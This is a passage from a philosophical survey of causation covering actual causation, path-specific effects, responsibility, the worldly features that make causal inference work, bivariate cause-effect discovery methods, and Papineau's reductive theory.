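Woodward (2022), in *Mysteries of Actual Causation*, accordingly doubts that there is a single notion of actual causation. Some claims concern what he calls causal selection, as when people name a dropped match as the cause of a fire and leave out the oxygen. Others concern actual causal contribution. Normality influences claims about selection but seems to have less influence on claims about contribution. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, similarly separates a selective notion of cause from a pre-selective one, and argues that philosophers have confused them. Suzy's case is about contribution, while the experiments in *Cause and Norm* are about selection.

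### Why norms affect the judgments

Later psychologists have confirmed that norms influence causal selection but disagree about why. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argued in 2016 that the question "Did Smith cause the problem?" is ambiguous, because it can be about what Smith's action contributed or about whether he is accountable. Across five experiments, they found that people's answers also depended on whether the person acted intentionally and knew the rule. This is to be expected if subjects were judging accountability, but it is harder to explain if they were judging only how abnormal the action was. The red wire is a difficulty for this account because a wire can't be accountable, but people may extend the language of accountability to machines, as when they say a faulty part is "to blame".

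In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose conclude from their experiments that theories based on what is normal or typical give too little weight to rules about what people ought to do. They would therefore reject a single scale on which rarity and rule-breaking count alike.

Other theories also link causation to counterfactuals, but make the link quantitative. On these theories, people imagine many ways things could have gone, mostly normal ones, and call a factor a cause to the extent that the outcome correlates with it across those possibilities. According to course slides from the University of Edinburgh, Tadeg Quillien and Michael Barlev tested this idea by simulating the 2020 American presidential election many times and calculating how strongly a Biden victory in each state correlated with his winning the presidency. These correlations predicted well how much 207 Americans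 thought each state had caused his victory.

The pen example shows how such a measure produces the effect of norms. Suppose that people imagine the professor taking a pen in 10 per cent of the possibilities and the assistant in 90 per cent, independently of each other, and that the pens run out only if both take one. The correlation with the shortage is then about 0.94 for the professor and 0.10 for the assistant, because the shortage happens in nearly every case where the professor takes a pen. If one person taking a pen were enough, the two figures would change places, because the assistant would usually have taken a pen anyway. In 2017 Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe found the same reversal in people's judgments and called it abnormal deflation. When either factor is enough, people see the abnormal one as less of a cause.

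Abnormal deflation fits the idea that these judgments direct people to useful interventions, because stopping the professor would achieve nothing if the assistant taking a pen were enough to cause the problem. But the same measure gives Suzy and Billy equal scores if people think their throws are equally likely, no matter whose stone arrives first.

In The Brains Blog's *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe describes how values affect which possibilities people consider. The chance that someone thinks of a possibility x is roughly proportional to F(x) × e^(V(x)/t), where F(x) is how frequent she believes x is, V(x) is how good she thinks it would be, and t controls how much her values matter. Suppose she gives a society without racism a frequency of 0.01 and a racist one 0.99, but rates the first 5t better. Since e^5 is about 148, the weights are in the ratio 1.48 to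 0.99, and she thinks of the society without racism about 60 per cent of the time.

Knobe uses this to explain why people resist saying that a woman's genes for dark skin cause her illiteracy, when she is illiterate because a racist society denied her an education. They readily imagine a better society, in which her genes would have made no difference to her literacy. Woodward agrees that values influence which changes people consider.

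### Effects along one path

In his 2017 paper, Hitchcock tries to explain the usefulness of actual causation without relying on what is normal. He starts from the version of the story in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, and let BT be the same for Billy. WS is 1 if the window shatters. Then:

BT = 1 − ST

WS = max(ST, BT)

The second equation makes WS equal to the larger of the two values, so one throw is enough to break the window. Suzy throws, so ST = 1, BT = 0 and WS = 1. If we change ST to 0, BT becomes 1 and WS stays 1. Suzy's throw affects the window in two ways, which cancel out. Her stone breaks it, and her throw keeps Billy from breaking it.

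To isolate the first effect, we hold BT at its actual value, 0, and change ST to 0. Then WS = max(0, 0) = 0, and the window survives. Hitchcock calls this a path-specific effect because it is the part of Suzy's influence that goes directly from her throw to the window, not through Billy. On his view, to claim actual causation is to report an effect of this kind.

When both children throw, the equations need two more variables, SH and BH, for whether each stone hits the bottle. BS is 1 if the bottle shatters:

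SH = ST

BH = BT × (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

Both throw, so Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1), Billy's does not (BH = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we hold BH at 0 and change Suzy's throw (ST) to 0, BS becomes 0, so her throw has a path-specific effect. Billy's throw (BT) has no such effect, because if we change BT to 0, the bottle still shatters whichever of the other variables we hold at their actual values. The equations thus reproduce the ordinary verdict that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. We still need to explain why anybody would want to know this.

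Hitchcock answers that knowing about causal paths helps people plan several actions together. Suppose Chris wants to protect the window and can stop both children. To see that this will work, he has to ask what stopping Suzy would achieve if he also stops Billy, that is, what effect Suzy's throw has with Billy's held at 0. In a talk at the Collège de France, Hitchcock held that people can make one-off decisions without knowing about causal paths, but need to know about them for plans with several steps.

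His more realistic example is a city council that considers making helmets compulsory for cyclists. Helmets protect heads in accidents, but they might also cause accidents, for example by making drivers less careful. The psychologist Ian Walker reported in 2007 that drivers left him less room when overtaking if he wore a helmet. The law might also put people off cycling, which would reduce head injuries in a way the council does not want.

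Distinguishing paths can help the council choose a better policy. Suppose that 2 per cent of the city's 10,000 cyclists have an accident each year and that half of these injure their heads, which makes 100 head injuries. With helmets, only 40 per cent of accidents injure the head, but the accident rate rises to 3 per cent. If everyone keeps cycling, the law leads to 120 head injuries. If the council also builds cycle lanes that hold the accident rate at 2 per cent, there are only 80. The law's total effect without the lanes is harmful, but its effect along the protective path makes it worth passing together with them. Hitchcock warns that a path-specific effect is only part of an effective strategy, and that acting on it alone can have the opposite of the intended result.

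The example shows that path-specific effects matter to planners, but not that planners need the concept of an actual cause. They can work out every such effect from the equations, which are part of the causal structure that Hitchcock and Knobe said was enough for prediction. Fischer agrees that Chris needs to know about combinations of interventions, but points out that he would need the same combination if Billy's stone had arrived first. When both stones are in the air, holding BH at 0 in practice means blocking Billy's stone or moving the bottle. Knowing that Suzy's stone was the one that hit does not help Chris choose.

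The distinction may still help people control outcomes when they do not know the equations. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock and Billy a pebble, and a child sees the bottle break. If she credits the rock, she learns that rocks can break bottles, but if she credits the pebble, she may later try to break a bottle with a pebble and fail. We often learn what kinds of things do from particular cases, so we need to attribute each outcome to the right event. Crediting Billy in the original story would do no harm, because his stone would have broken the bottle too, but learners seldom know this in advance. On this defence, we single out Suzy's throw in the original story as a by-product of a habit that is useful in other cases.

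### Holding someone responsible

Hitchcock also observes that actual causation is typically backward-looking. We can make claims about the actual causes of future events, but we mostly look for an actual cause after something has happened. After the throws, it is natural to hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone hit nothing, but before them we aren't entitled to assume that it will hit nothing.

Woodward holds that claims of actual causation answer distinctive questions and are not the foundation for type-level claims. Type-level questions are typically about what would follow from a possible change, so the reasoning runs forwards. Someone who finds a broken bottle reasons backwards from the effect to its cause, often to decide who is responsible. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern gives the example of a driver who admits that it was raining and that he was drunk, but says that faulty brakes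 caused the accident and that he is therefore suing the manufacturer.

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. This test would clear Suzy, because Billy would have broken the bottle if she hadn't. That is a poor excuse, and a concept of actual causation that counts her throw as a cause avoids the mistake. But a practice of assigning responsibility also needs a reason to treat her differently from Billy, who aimed just as well and had the same intention.

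Whether there is such a reason depends on what responsibility is for. The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that punishment serves to reform the wrongdoer and deter others. Fischer imagines two assassins, Suzy and Billy, who fire at the same victim without knowing about each other. Suzy's bullet arrives first. If the aim is to prevent future killings, we have as much reason to discourage Billy as Suzy.

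Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they do, whether or not punishing them has good effects. One of them, the legal philosopher Michael Moore, argues that a person who kills deserves more punishment than one who tries equally hard and fails. He appeals to the relief people feel after a near miss, and thinks Billy could appropriately feel it too, since Suzy did the killing. His opponents explain the feeling in other ways, and many would say that Billy was only lucky. But if Moore is right, a concept that separates Suzy from Billy marks a moral difference between them.

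### Fischer's challenge of purpose

Fischer concludes that the two goals make conflicting demands on the concept. He examines a definition by Halpern and Hitchcock, one clause of which keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. In this case, someone who wants to protect bottles would do better with a concept that lacks the clause, because the clause hides a threat. For a retributivist, dropping the clause would mean treating an attempted killing like a completed one. Fischer calls this the challenge of purpose. Improving the concept for one use may make it worse for another, so there may be no single improved concept.

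The two goals conflict over only part of the definition. Both give us reason to require that the cause and the effect actually occurred, to leave out irrelevant details, and to prefer abnormal factors. A doctor who treats back pain has to find out which of its many possible causes this patient has, just as a court has to find out what actually happened. The clause that excludes Billy can also help with control in other cases. Suppose that A loads a gun for B, who doesn't fire it, and C kills a prisoner by loading and firing his own gun. The clause keeps A's loading from counting as a cause, and anyone trying to save the prisoner can ignore A. Fischer therefore does not recommend simply dropping the clause.

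In his review of Woodward's book, Fischer compares causal reasoning to a Swiss Army knife. Someone who redesigned the knife to turn screws better but made it worse at opening bottles would have misunderstood what it is. Fischer thinks that judging causal reasoning only by how well it serves control may distort it in the same way, because we care about the difference between Suzy and Billy partly in order to assign responsibility.

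### Three concepts of actual causation

If one tool cannot do every job well, we could use several. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, had already proposed this for the goal of intervention alone. He distinguishes the concepts by what we have to hold fixed or change before the effect depends on the cause:

| Concept | When the effect depends on the cause | Example | What prevents the effect |
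|---|---|---|---|
| Total actual cause | As things stand | A lone assassin shoots | Stopping the assassin |
| Path-changing actual cause | If we hold other facts as they actually were | A trainee shoots, and her supervisor would have shot if she had not | Stopping the trainee, then dealing with the supervisor |
| Contributing actual cause | If we also set other facts to values they did not have | Trainee and supervisor shoot together, and either bullet would kill | Stopping both independently |

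Every total cause is also a path-changing cause, and every path-changing cause is also a contributing cause. The table gives cases that do not fall under a narrower concept. The broadest concept has a further condition, similar to the one that excludes Billy.

Fischer uses the distinction to explain cases where two factors both seem to be causes, but not equally. In one, a henchman shoots whenever his gang leader does, their bullets strike an enemy at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. The leader is a total cause, since nobody would have fired if he had not, while the henchman is only a contributing cause. Similarly, when the major and the sergeant both order soldiers to advance, the major is a total cause because the soldiers would have obeyed him if he had ordered a retreat. Lewis and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer deny that the sergeant is a cause at all. Fischer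 replies that keeping the soldiers in place by silencing their officers would require silencing both.

Knowing what kind of cause something is can prevent mistakes. If a fuse blows whenever someone starts the toaster, it is only a path-changing cause of her missing breakfast, even though it seems to be the problem. Without the fuse, a short circuit would start a fire, so replacing it with something that never blows would make things much worse. If eight of eleven board members vote against a policy, each of the eight is a contributing cause of its defeat, and its supporters have to win over at least three of them.

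The distinction fits the bottle case less well. Suzy's throw is a path-changing cause, which correctly implies that stopping her is not enough. But Fischer says such causes matter in practice because of backups, like the supervisor, that become threats only after the first intervention. Billy's stone is already in the air, so in practice the bottle's protector is in the same position as someone facing two contributing causes. Yet Billy's throw falls under none of the three concepts, because the condition on the broadest one excludes it.

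### What each response costs

People could start counting Billy's throw as a cause. Anyone protecting bottles would then have a complete list of what to stop. But the revised concept would be worse for learning from particular cases, and a retributivist would object that it confuses succeeding with failing. It would also be hard to get people to adopt it, because they firmly believe that Billy's throw was not a cause. They would gain little from the change, since they can already say that Billy's stone would have broken the bottle.

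Splitting the concept, as Fischer tentatively suggests, would allow each version to suit its own goal, but people would have to keep track of which version they were using. An engineer and a lawyer investigating the same crash may both ask what caused it, and they already risk misunderstanding each other. It is also unclear how many concepts there should be. Hall has separated production from dependence, Woodward separates selection from contribution, and Fischer's three concepts serve intervention alone, so responsibility might need a fourth. Experiments could test whether ordinary people already distinguish any of these. If they don't, the proposal is a reform, and its supporters would have to show that people who adopted it did better.

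Woodward could instead accept that one imperfect concept serves several goals. He would not have to give up anything central, since on The Brains Blog he describes finding relationships that support manipulation as only "one of the most important goals" of causal reasoning. But each added goal makes it easier to excuse features of the concept that don't help with control, so he would have to show independently that people have that goal and are right to pursue it.

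That is difficult for responsibility. If the goal is to give people what they deserve for the harm they actually caused, a concept that identifies who actually caused it serves the goal by definition. To avoid circularity, a functional theorist would have to explain why we should care who caused the harm, and not just who tried to. Deterrence does not explain this, since it gives us the same reason to punish Billy. Compensation might, because the bottle's owner needs someone to pay, and a rule that charges the person whose stone hit is easy to apply and leaves her with one claim to make. But she could also charge both throwers, and, as with Kutach's two rocks, the goal of control does not explain why it seems fairer to charge only one.

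## What the world must be like for causal reasoning to work

A picture of a disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same picture turned upside down looks like a dent. Either picture could show either shape, because a dent lit from below looks the same as a bump lit from above. People see only one shape in each picture because human vision works as though light came from above. Since outdoor light nearly always comes from above, people nearly always see the correct shape there.

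Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, use this comparison to explain why causal reasoning succeeds. Methods of finding causes also rely on general facts about the world, which the paper calls the "worldly infrastructure" of causal reasoning. The paper concerns type-level claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer" and leaves aside cases like Suzy and Billy's, because researchers have no agreed method for discovering actual causes.

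### Five features of the world

Many pairs of variables are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. The result of a coin toss is independent of the temperature outside and of share prices. Randomised experiments depend on this. If everything were correlated with everything else, patients assigned to a drug by coin toss would differ systematically from the others in age or diet, and no other method of assignment would help. The independence can be approximate, as long as treating the variables as independent doesn't lead to wrong conclusions.

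Interventions are often possible too. The pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas obey the equation PV = kT, where k is constant for a given amount of gas. The equation does not show which quantities are causes. But an experimenter can fix the volume by putting the gas in a rigid box and fix the temperature by standing the box in a large bath of warm water. Neither depends on the pressure, so in this arrangement volume and temperature cause the pressure. If the gas were under a sliding piston with a fixed weight on top, pressure and temperature would determine the volume instead. In a "superdeterministic" world, a hidden factor would influence both the experimenter's choice of temperature and the pressure she measured, so she would never really be intervening and could learn nothing this way.

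A system is modular to the extent that people can change some of its causal relationships without changing others. Heating one of two connected springs alters its stiffness but not the stiffness of the other. Geneticists rely on modularity when they disable a gene to find out what it does. If disabling one gene changed how all the others interact, geneticists would learn little about how the genes normally work.

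The way a cause produces its effect is also often independent of how common each value of the cause is. For example, weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures. If meteorologists closed most of the stations in valleys, the average station would be higher and colder, but a station at 1,000 metres would be as warm as before. The reverse relationship, from temperature to altitude, would change: the stations that record five degrees would have a higher average altitude, because fewer low ones would be left. Machine learning researchers call this independence the principle of independent mechanisms.

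Finally, large-scale behaviour is often independent of small-scale detail. The pressure of a gas hardly depends on which molecule is where, and engineers can design a bulldozer without knowing about quarks. Where this independence fails, causal claims become ambiguous. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds that seem to affect the heart differently. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind goes up.

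### Principles that use these features

Weinberger and colleagues distinguish the features from what they call connecting principles, rules for drawing causal conclusions from them. In a drug trial, the feature is that the coin tosses are independent of everything else that affects recovery. The connecting principle is that if treated patients recover more often than untreated ones, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, one may infer that the drug causes recovery. In the comparison with vision, the features correspond to light coming from above, and the principles to how people see shapes from shading.

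Interventionism supplies another connecting principle, which lets people infer causes from changes under interventions. If interventions were never possible, nobody could apply this principle, and it is hard to see why people would have developed a concept of causation tied to it.

According to the common-cause principle, if X and Y are correlated, then X causes Y, Y causes X, or they have one or more common causes. In a world without this connection between correlations and interventions, two things could always go together even though changing either would not affect the other and no change to a third thing would affect both.

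A more general principle, the causal Markov condition, is that once we take account of a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of every other variable except its effects. In the invented population of smokers and non-smokers, for example, stained fingers were no longer a sign of lung cancer once we looked at the two groups separately. The usual proof of the condition assumes that each variable depends only on its direct causes and a "noise term", which stands for all other influences on it, and that the noise terms are independent of one another.

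The distinction between features and principles is not always sharp. The 2023 paper classes the Markov condition as a connecting principle, but Weinberger, Williams and Woodward's *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* (2026), a short summary of that paper, lists systematic relationships of this kind among the features. Both classifications are reasonable, since researchers follow the condition as a rule, and the rule is reliable because correlations in our world are systematically connected with what happens under interventions.

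### How independence reveals direction

The Markov condition is not much use unless some variables are independent. If ten variables were all correlated with one another, whatever else we took into account, the condition would allow more than three million causal orders. With as few as three variables, a single case of independence can be enough to settle the order.

Papineau uses anxiety, weight and blood pressure as an example. Imagine a survey of 10,000 people with these results:

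| Group | People | With high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious and overweight | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Anxious only | 2,500 | 750 |
| Overweight only | 2,500 | 750 |
| Neither | 2,500 | 250 |

Anxiety and weight are independent, since half of the anxious people are overweight and so are half of the others. But both are correlated with blood pressure. Forty per cent of anxious people have high blood pressure, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, and the figures are the same for overweight people compared with everyone else. By the common-cause principle, blood pressure must be causally connected to both anxiety and weight.

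Suppose high blood pressure caused both anxiety and weight gain. Then, by the Markov condition, anxiety and weight would be independent both among people with high blood pressure and among people without it. Two-thirds of the 3,000 people with high blood pressure are anxious and two-thirds are overweight, so about 1,333 of them should be both. Three-sevenths of the other 7,000 are anxious and three-sevenths are overweight, so about 1,286 of them should be both. That makes a total of 2,619, but only 2,500 people in the survey were both anxious and overweight.

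The same calculation rules out a chain in which anxiety raises blood pressure and high blood pressure leads to weight gain, or the reverse. The remaining explanation is that anxiety and excess weight each raise blood pressure and have no causal connection with each other.

This reasoning needs two further assumptions. The first, called faithfulness, is that causally connected variables are correlated. It fails if two effects cancel exactly, as in the example of contraceptive pills and blood clots, but Papineau points out that this would be a freak coincidence. The second is that no common cause is missing from the survey. If social class affected both anxiety and blood pressure, the results could be the same even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure. Even then, the survey would show that high blood pressure causes neither anxiety nor weight gain, so a doctor would know not to treat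 anxiety by lowering blood pressure.

### Telling cause from effect with two variables

This method doesn't work with data on only two variables. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) explains that researchers in that case can't tell cause from effect without interventions or additional assumptions. One such assumption is that a mechanism is independent of its inputs.

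Suppose X is the number rolled on a die and Y is X plus the result of a coin toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be the same or one higher, so the coin's contribution is independent of the cause. In the other direction, the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. This suggests that Y is not the cause. A researcher who had only a list of X and Y values could find this difference by checking both directions.

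The method assumes that the noise is added to the effect. Some relationships look the same in both directions, such as a straight-line relationship between two quantities that both have bell-shaped distributions.

Weinberger and colleagues write that such methods perform "well above chance" on cases where researchers already know the direction, but this overstates what the study they cite showed. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014, published in a journal in 2016), Mooij, Peters and colleagues collected 100 real pairs of variables, including altitude and temperature, and tested 37 methods on 95 of them. One of the best methods overall was right 63 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 10 points either way, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They concluded that they had too few pairs to establish that any of the methods worked. Many pairs came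 from the same data sets, so the collection was equivalent to only 37 independent pairs. Because they compared so many methods, they would have needed about 120 for an accuracy of 65 per cent to be significant.

Later results are better. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, compared several methods on nearly the same pairs, with no tuning and an answer required for every pair. The SLOPE method scored 77.2 per cent. Its published score of 82.4 per cent left out pairs on which it gave no answer. Stienstra's own method, which sorts the values of one variable by the other and measures how much an ordinary file compressor can shrink the result, scored 76 per cent on the same 100 pairs. It scored 74.7 per cent on a slightly larger set, with a margin of error from 63 to 85, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, trained a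 neural network entirely on artificial data and report that it tells cause from effect in pairs of variables more accurately than other networks trained in advance in this way.

Other recent scores are lower. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), two versions of a new method scored 66.3 and 54.1 per cent. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports 68.4 per cent for its method, and most of the methods it compares have overlapping margins of error.

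It now seems likely that data on two variables often contain some information about causal direction, but even the best methods get about one pair in four wrong. They may also be using clues unrelated to independent mechanisms. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that in this collection causes take a limited set of values more often than effects do, which might be an accident of how Mooij and colleagues chose the pairs. Stienstra also tried the compression method on artificial relationships that should have contained no information about direction. It was right 78 per cent of the time for one kind of curve and never for another, so it must have been responding partly to the shape of the data. The collection also excludes pairs that are correlated only because of a common cause, which are a frequent problem in practice.

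### Why the world has these features

Weinberger and colleagues also ask why the features are present, and expect the answer to vary from system to system. Their main example from physics is that forces weaken with distance. At distances larger than an atom, only gravity and electromagnetism matter. Ordinary objects are electrically neutral, so electromagnetism seldom produces correlations between them, and the gravity between them is too weak to do so. A 70-kilogram person standing a metre from a coin pulls on it about two billion times less strongly than the earth does, so where the spectators stand makes no practical difference to a coin toss.

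Contact with the surroundings also removes correlations. Two gas molecules have correlated motions just after they collide, but each then hits many others, and their motions soon become independent.

Whether two variables are independent can also depend on how finely we measure them and over what period. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may be correlated with where its owner is sitting, because of gravity, but the position of the cup is not. An agronomist studying a five-year period can treat rainfall as independent of crops, even if farming changes the climate in the long run. This partly answers philosophers who say that everything in an event's past was among its causes. Their claim may hold if we describe the world in complete detail, but nobody reasons about causes at that level.

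Physical forces do not explain why organisms are modular. Biologists have suggested that natural selection often favours organisms whose parts can change separately.

These explanations are sketches, and weak forces cannot fully explain independence. Two objects that never affected each other could still be correlated because of how they started out, like two clocks set to the same time. *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* acknowledges that independence depends on starting conditions as well as the laws of nature. So a law connecting X and Y does not guarantee that X causes Y. But Weinberger and colleagues do not explain why the starting conditions in our world were so favourable.

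### The argument from success

The evidence that the world has these features comes partly from the success of the methods that rely on them. The argument has five steps:

1. Some methods of discovering causes, such as randomised experiments, reliably produce knowledge.
2. If the world has the features, that would explain why these methods succeed.
3. Nobody has proposed a serious alternative explanation.
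4. In many cases we can also observe the features directly, for example by checking that two variables are independent.
5. Therefore the world has these features, and they are an essential part of why the methods succeed.

Scientists often infer what the world is like from the success of a method. For example, geneticists predict people's risk of some diseases by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The success of these predictions suggests that many genes, each with a small effect, influence the diseases, which also helps explain why earlier searches for single genes with large effects often produced results that nobody could repeat.

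The argument resembles a well-known one for scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true. Realists say that their success would otherwise be a miracle. Critics reply that a different theory might predict the same observations, and that some successful theories were badly wrong about what exists. For example, nineteenth-century physicists made good predictions about light while believing that it travelled through a substance called the ether.

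Weinberger and colleagues think their argument avoids both problems. Nobody has described a different set of features that would explain the success of causal methods equally well, and there is direct evidence for the features they list. The causal claims that these methods establish are also less vulnerable to changes in theory. "Aspirin relieves headaches" requires only that taking aspirin makes a difference to headaches, so it would survive a new theory of how the drug works. They do allow for exceptions. For example, before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists experimenting with cathode rays could not have known to control for X-rays.

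The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 5, because a method can succeed even when its assumptions are false. Mooij and colleagues took methods that assume additive noise and no hidden common causes, and tested them on artificial data that broke these assumptions. Several still scored between 63 and 85 per cent across the artificial and real data. Similarly, researchers can replace faithfulness with any of several weaker assumptions. A method's success is therefore evidence for something like its assumptions, but not necessarily for the assumptions themselves.

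A sceptic could also ask how we know that the methods succeed. We mostly check one experiment against others, or act on its result and see what happens. In a superdeterministic world, a hidden factor could make all these checks agree even if the methods were wrong. Weinberger and colleagues consider such possibilities far-fetched, and other sciences have no better answer to such scepticism. A more practical limit is that causal methods work very well in drug trials but less well for pairs of variables, and in subjects such as nutrition, researchers often disagree about whether their conclusions are right. The argument supports the presence of the features only where the methods demonstrably work.

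### Where causal notions may fail

If causal reasoning depends on these features, it may not apply to systems that lack them. Weinberger and colleagues suggest that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, may describe some systems of this kind. It is natural to say that the sun's mass causes the space around it to curve. An interventionist would ask how the curvature would differ if the mass were different. Newton's theory gives a definite answer to the similar question of what the tides would be like if the moon were farther away. In general relativity there are three obstacles:

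- The theory's description of matter already depends partly on the geometry of space and time. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to change the matter and see how the geometry responds.
- If we imagine removing the matter from a region, the equations allow many kinds of empty space and time, and do not determine which of them would result.
- The equations also impose conditions on space as a whole, so a change in one place may require changes elsewhere, whereas an intervention has to leave other causes as they were.

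Philosophers still debate how serious these obstacles are. Weinberger and colleagues conclude only that if the obstacles are real, and enough of the other features are also missing, such systems have no straightforward causal description. Some causal claims about gravity would still be meaningful. Where gravity is weak, physicists can treat it as a small disturbance in a fixed background, so questions about what would happen if a mass moved have definite answers. Causal claims in genetics would be unaffected, because the features are present there.

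Weinberger and colleagues similarly argue that we developed our causal concepts for a world with certain features, so our judgments about imaginary worlds without those features are not reliable. They even doubt that there is always a fact about how the concepts apply in such worlds. Relying on these judgments is a mistake in the same way as relying on shading to judge shapes where light comes equally from all directions. This is an objection to a common way of testing claims about causation, in which philosophers describe a world very unlike ours. For example, they might imagine a world in which two things are correlated but neither causes the other and they have no common cause. If such a world seems possible, they conclude that the common-cause principle is not part of the concept of causation.

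Woodward can consistently set aside counterexamples from imagined worlds that lack these features, even though he appeals to interventions that the laws of nature rule out, such as moving the moon without otherwise affecting the tides. To work out what would happen if the moon were farther away, we use a well-tested theory and leave the rest of the world as it is. By contrast, a philosopher who imagines a world without these features has removed what made causal judgments reliable.

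### Papineau's reductive theory

Papineau starts from many of the same facts but draws a stronger conclusion, that the nature of causation explains why we can infer causes from data. Judea Pearl, by contrast, has called the possibility of such inference "a gift from the gods", as if it were good luck that correlations reveal causes.

He writes the example of weight (W), anxiety (A) and blood pressure (H) as three equations:

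W = e₁

A = e₂

H = aW + bA + e₃

The noise terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ stand for all the other influences on the three quantities. We can rearrange the last equation to make weight depend on blood pressure:

W = H/a + e₄, where e₄ = −(b/a)A − e₃/a

Both versions fit the same measurements, so we cannot tell from the equations alone whether weight affects blood pressure or the reverse. But the noise terms are independent only in the original version. In the rearranged version, e₄ contains anxiety and e₃, which both help to determine blood pressure, so e₄ is correlated with blood pressure, the supposed cause. Papineau takes the causal order to be the one that keeps the noise terms independent. On his theory, X causes Y if and only if Y depends on X, directly or through other quantities, in an ordered system of deterministic laws with independent noise terms.

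The common-cause principle follows from this theory. Two quantities in such a system are independent if they share no noise terms, so if they are correlated, one must depend on the other or both must depend on a third quantity. The theory also explains exceptions to the principle. The sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, although neither causes the other. Each depends on its own value in the previous year, and no law connects the two within a single year, so Papineau's theory does not imply any causal link.

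Papineau used to defend a simpler theory, on which causal order was just a pattern of correlations. He gave it up because of cases like the contraceptive pill, which could cause blood clots without being correlated with them. The pill can cause clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. His new theory allows for this because both effects appear in the equations even when they cancel out.

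The new theory has its own problems, because some contrived sets of equations have independent noise terms but put effects before causes. Papineau would exclude some of them because they are not genuine laws, and others because nobody could extend them to include further quantities or because they ignore the difference between large-scale and small-scale quantities. He leaves the details to a forthcoming book, and his reduction works only if he can state these restrictions without relying on causal notions. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main theories of causation, including those based on probabilities, provides a complete reduction.

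Weinberger and colleagues doubt that any reduction of this kind will succeed. They object that Papineau's earlier work considered only one of their features, the independence of noise terms, and gave no physical basis for it. Papineau's 2025 paper partly answers the second objection by pointing out that physicists give a similar explanation of why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, using deterministic laws and independent small-scale starting conditions.

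Papineau asks why Woodward does not go further. If correlations could identify the other causes that Woodward's definition of an intervention mentions, the definition would no longer be circular. Woodward replies that correlations do not determine causal order without some causal assumptions. Papineau answers that whenever they fail to determine it, correlations with further quantities could do so, though he admits the world may not always contain such quantities.

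It rarely matters in practice which of them is right. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient's weight or her blood pressure would use the same data and reach the same conclusion on either view. The two views differ over imaginary cases, such as a world containing only two hard particles, where one bumps into the other and sets it moving. Papineau thinks we can imagine the first particle causing the second to move, but that such a world is impossible because causation requires large-scale structure. Weinberger and colleagues would decline to say whether there is any causation in it.

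## Whether the approach needs a metaphysics of causation

Weinberger and colleagues refuse to say whether a world of two particles contains causation. This will not satisfy a metaphysician, who wants to know what causation is and does not learn that from being told what causal thinking is good for. Woodward's *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics* (2014) answers critics who complained that *Making Things Happen* gave no foundations, grounds or truth-makers (whatever in the world makes a claim true) for causal claims. He wrote the piece as a conversation with an imaginary metaphysician. Andersen (2019), in *Taking the Long View on Science, Metaphysics and Philosophy of Science*, thinks this character fairly summarizes many challenges that real philosophers have made.

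### What makes a causal claim true

Interventionists hold that scrubbing the stains off every smoker's fingers would not lower the rate of lung cancer. That claim is true even though nobody has tried the scrubbing, and the claim that scrubbing would halve the rate is false. The metaphysician wants to know what in the actual world accounts for the difference. Woodward can reply that smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, and that the stains do not cause cancer, but those are the causal facts she wanted him to explain. Lewis at least had an answer, in terms of the possible worlds most like ours, though Woodward and Hall both reject it.

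Hall and Paul look for a metaphysically reductive account, which would state what causal facts consist in without using causal terms. The functional approach does not supply one, because people can know that a relationship is useful without knowing what it is, just as sailors steered by compass for centuries before physicists could explain magnetism.

A functional theorist can't simply leave the metaphysics of causation to others. One of the five tasks on Hall's list is to describe the structures in the world that causal thinking responds to, and any explanation of why causal thinking succeeds depends on that description. If we can say only that some things would change under interventions on others, we have described what causal thinking gets right without explaining why it does.

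Hall thinks we can say more. In his 2006 review of *Making Things Happen*, he adapts a proposal by the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin. To determine whether a window would have broken if Suzy had not thrown her stone:

1. Take the complete physical state of the world at the moment she threw.
2. Change it only where she is, so that she stands there doing nothing.
3. Let the fundamental laws of physics determine how the changed state develops.
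4. See whether the window breaks in that future.

None of these steps mentions a cause. Hall does not have to compare whole worlds, as Lewis did, and he needs no miracles, because it doesn't matter how the world got into the changed state. The steps are his account of what makes the counterfactual true. Nobody could use them to check whether it is true, since nobody knows the complete state of the world.

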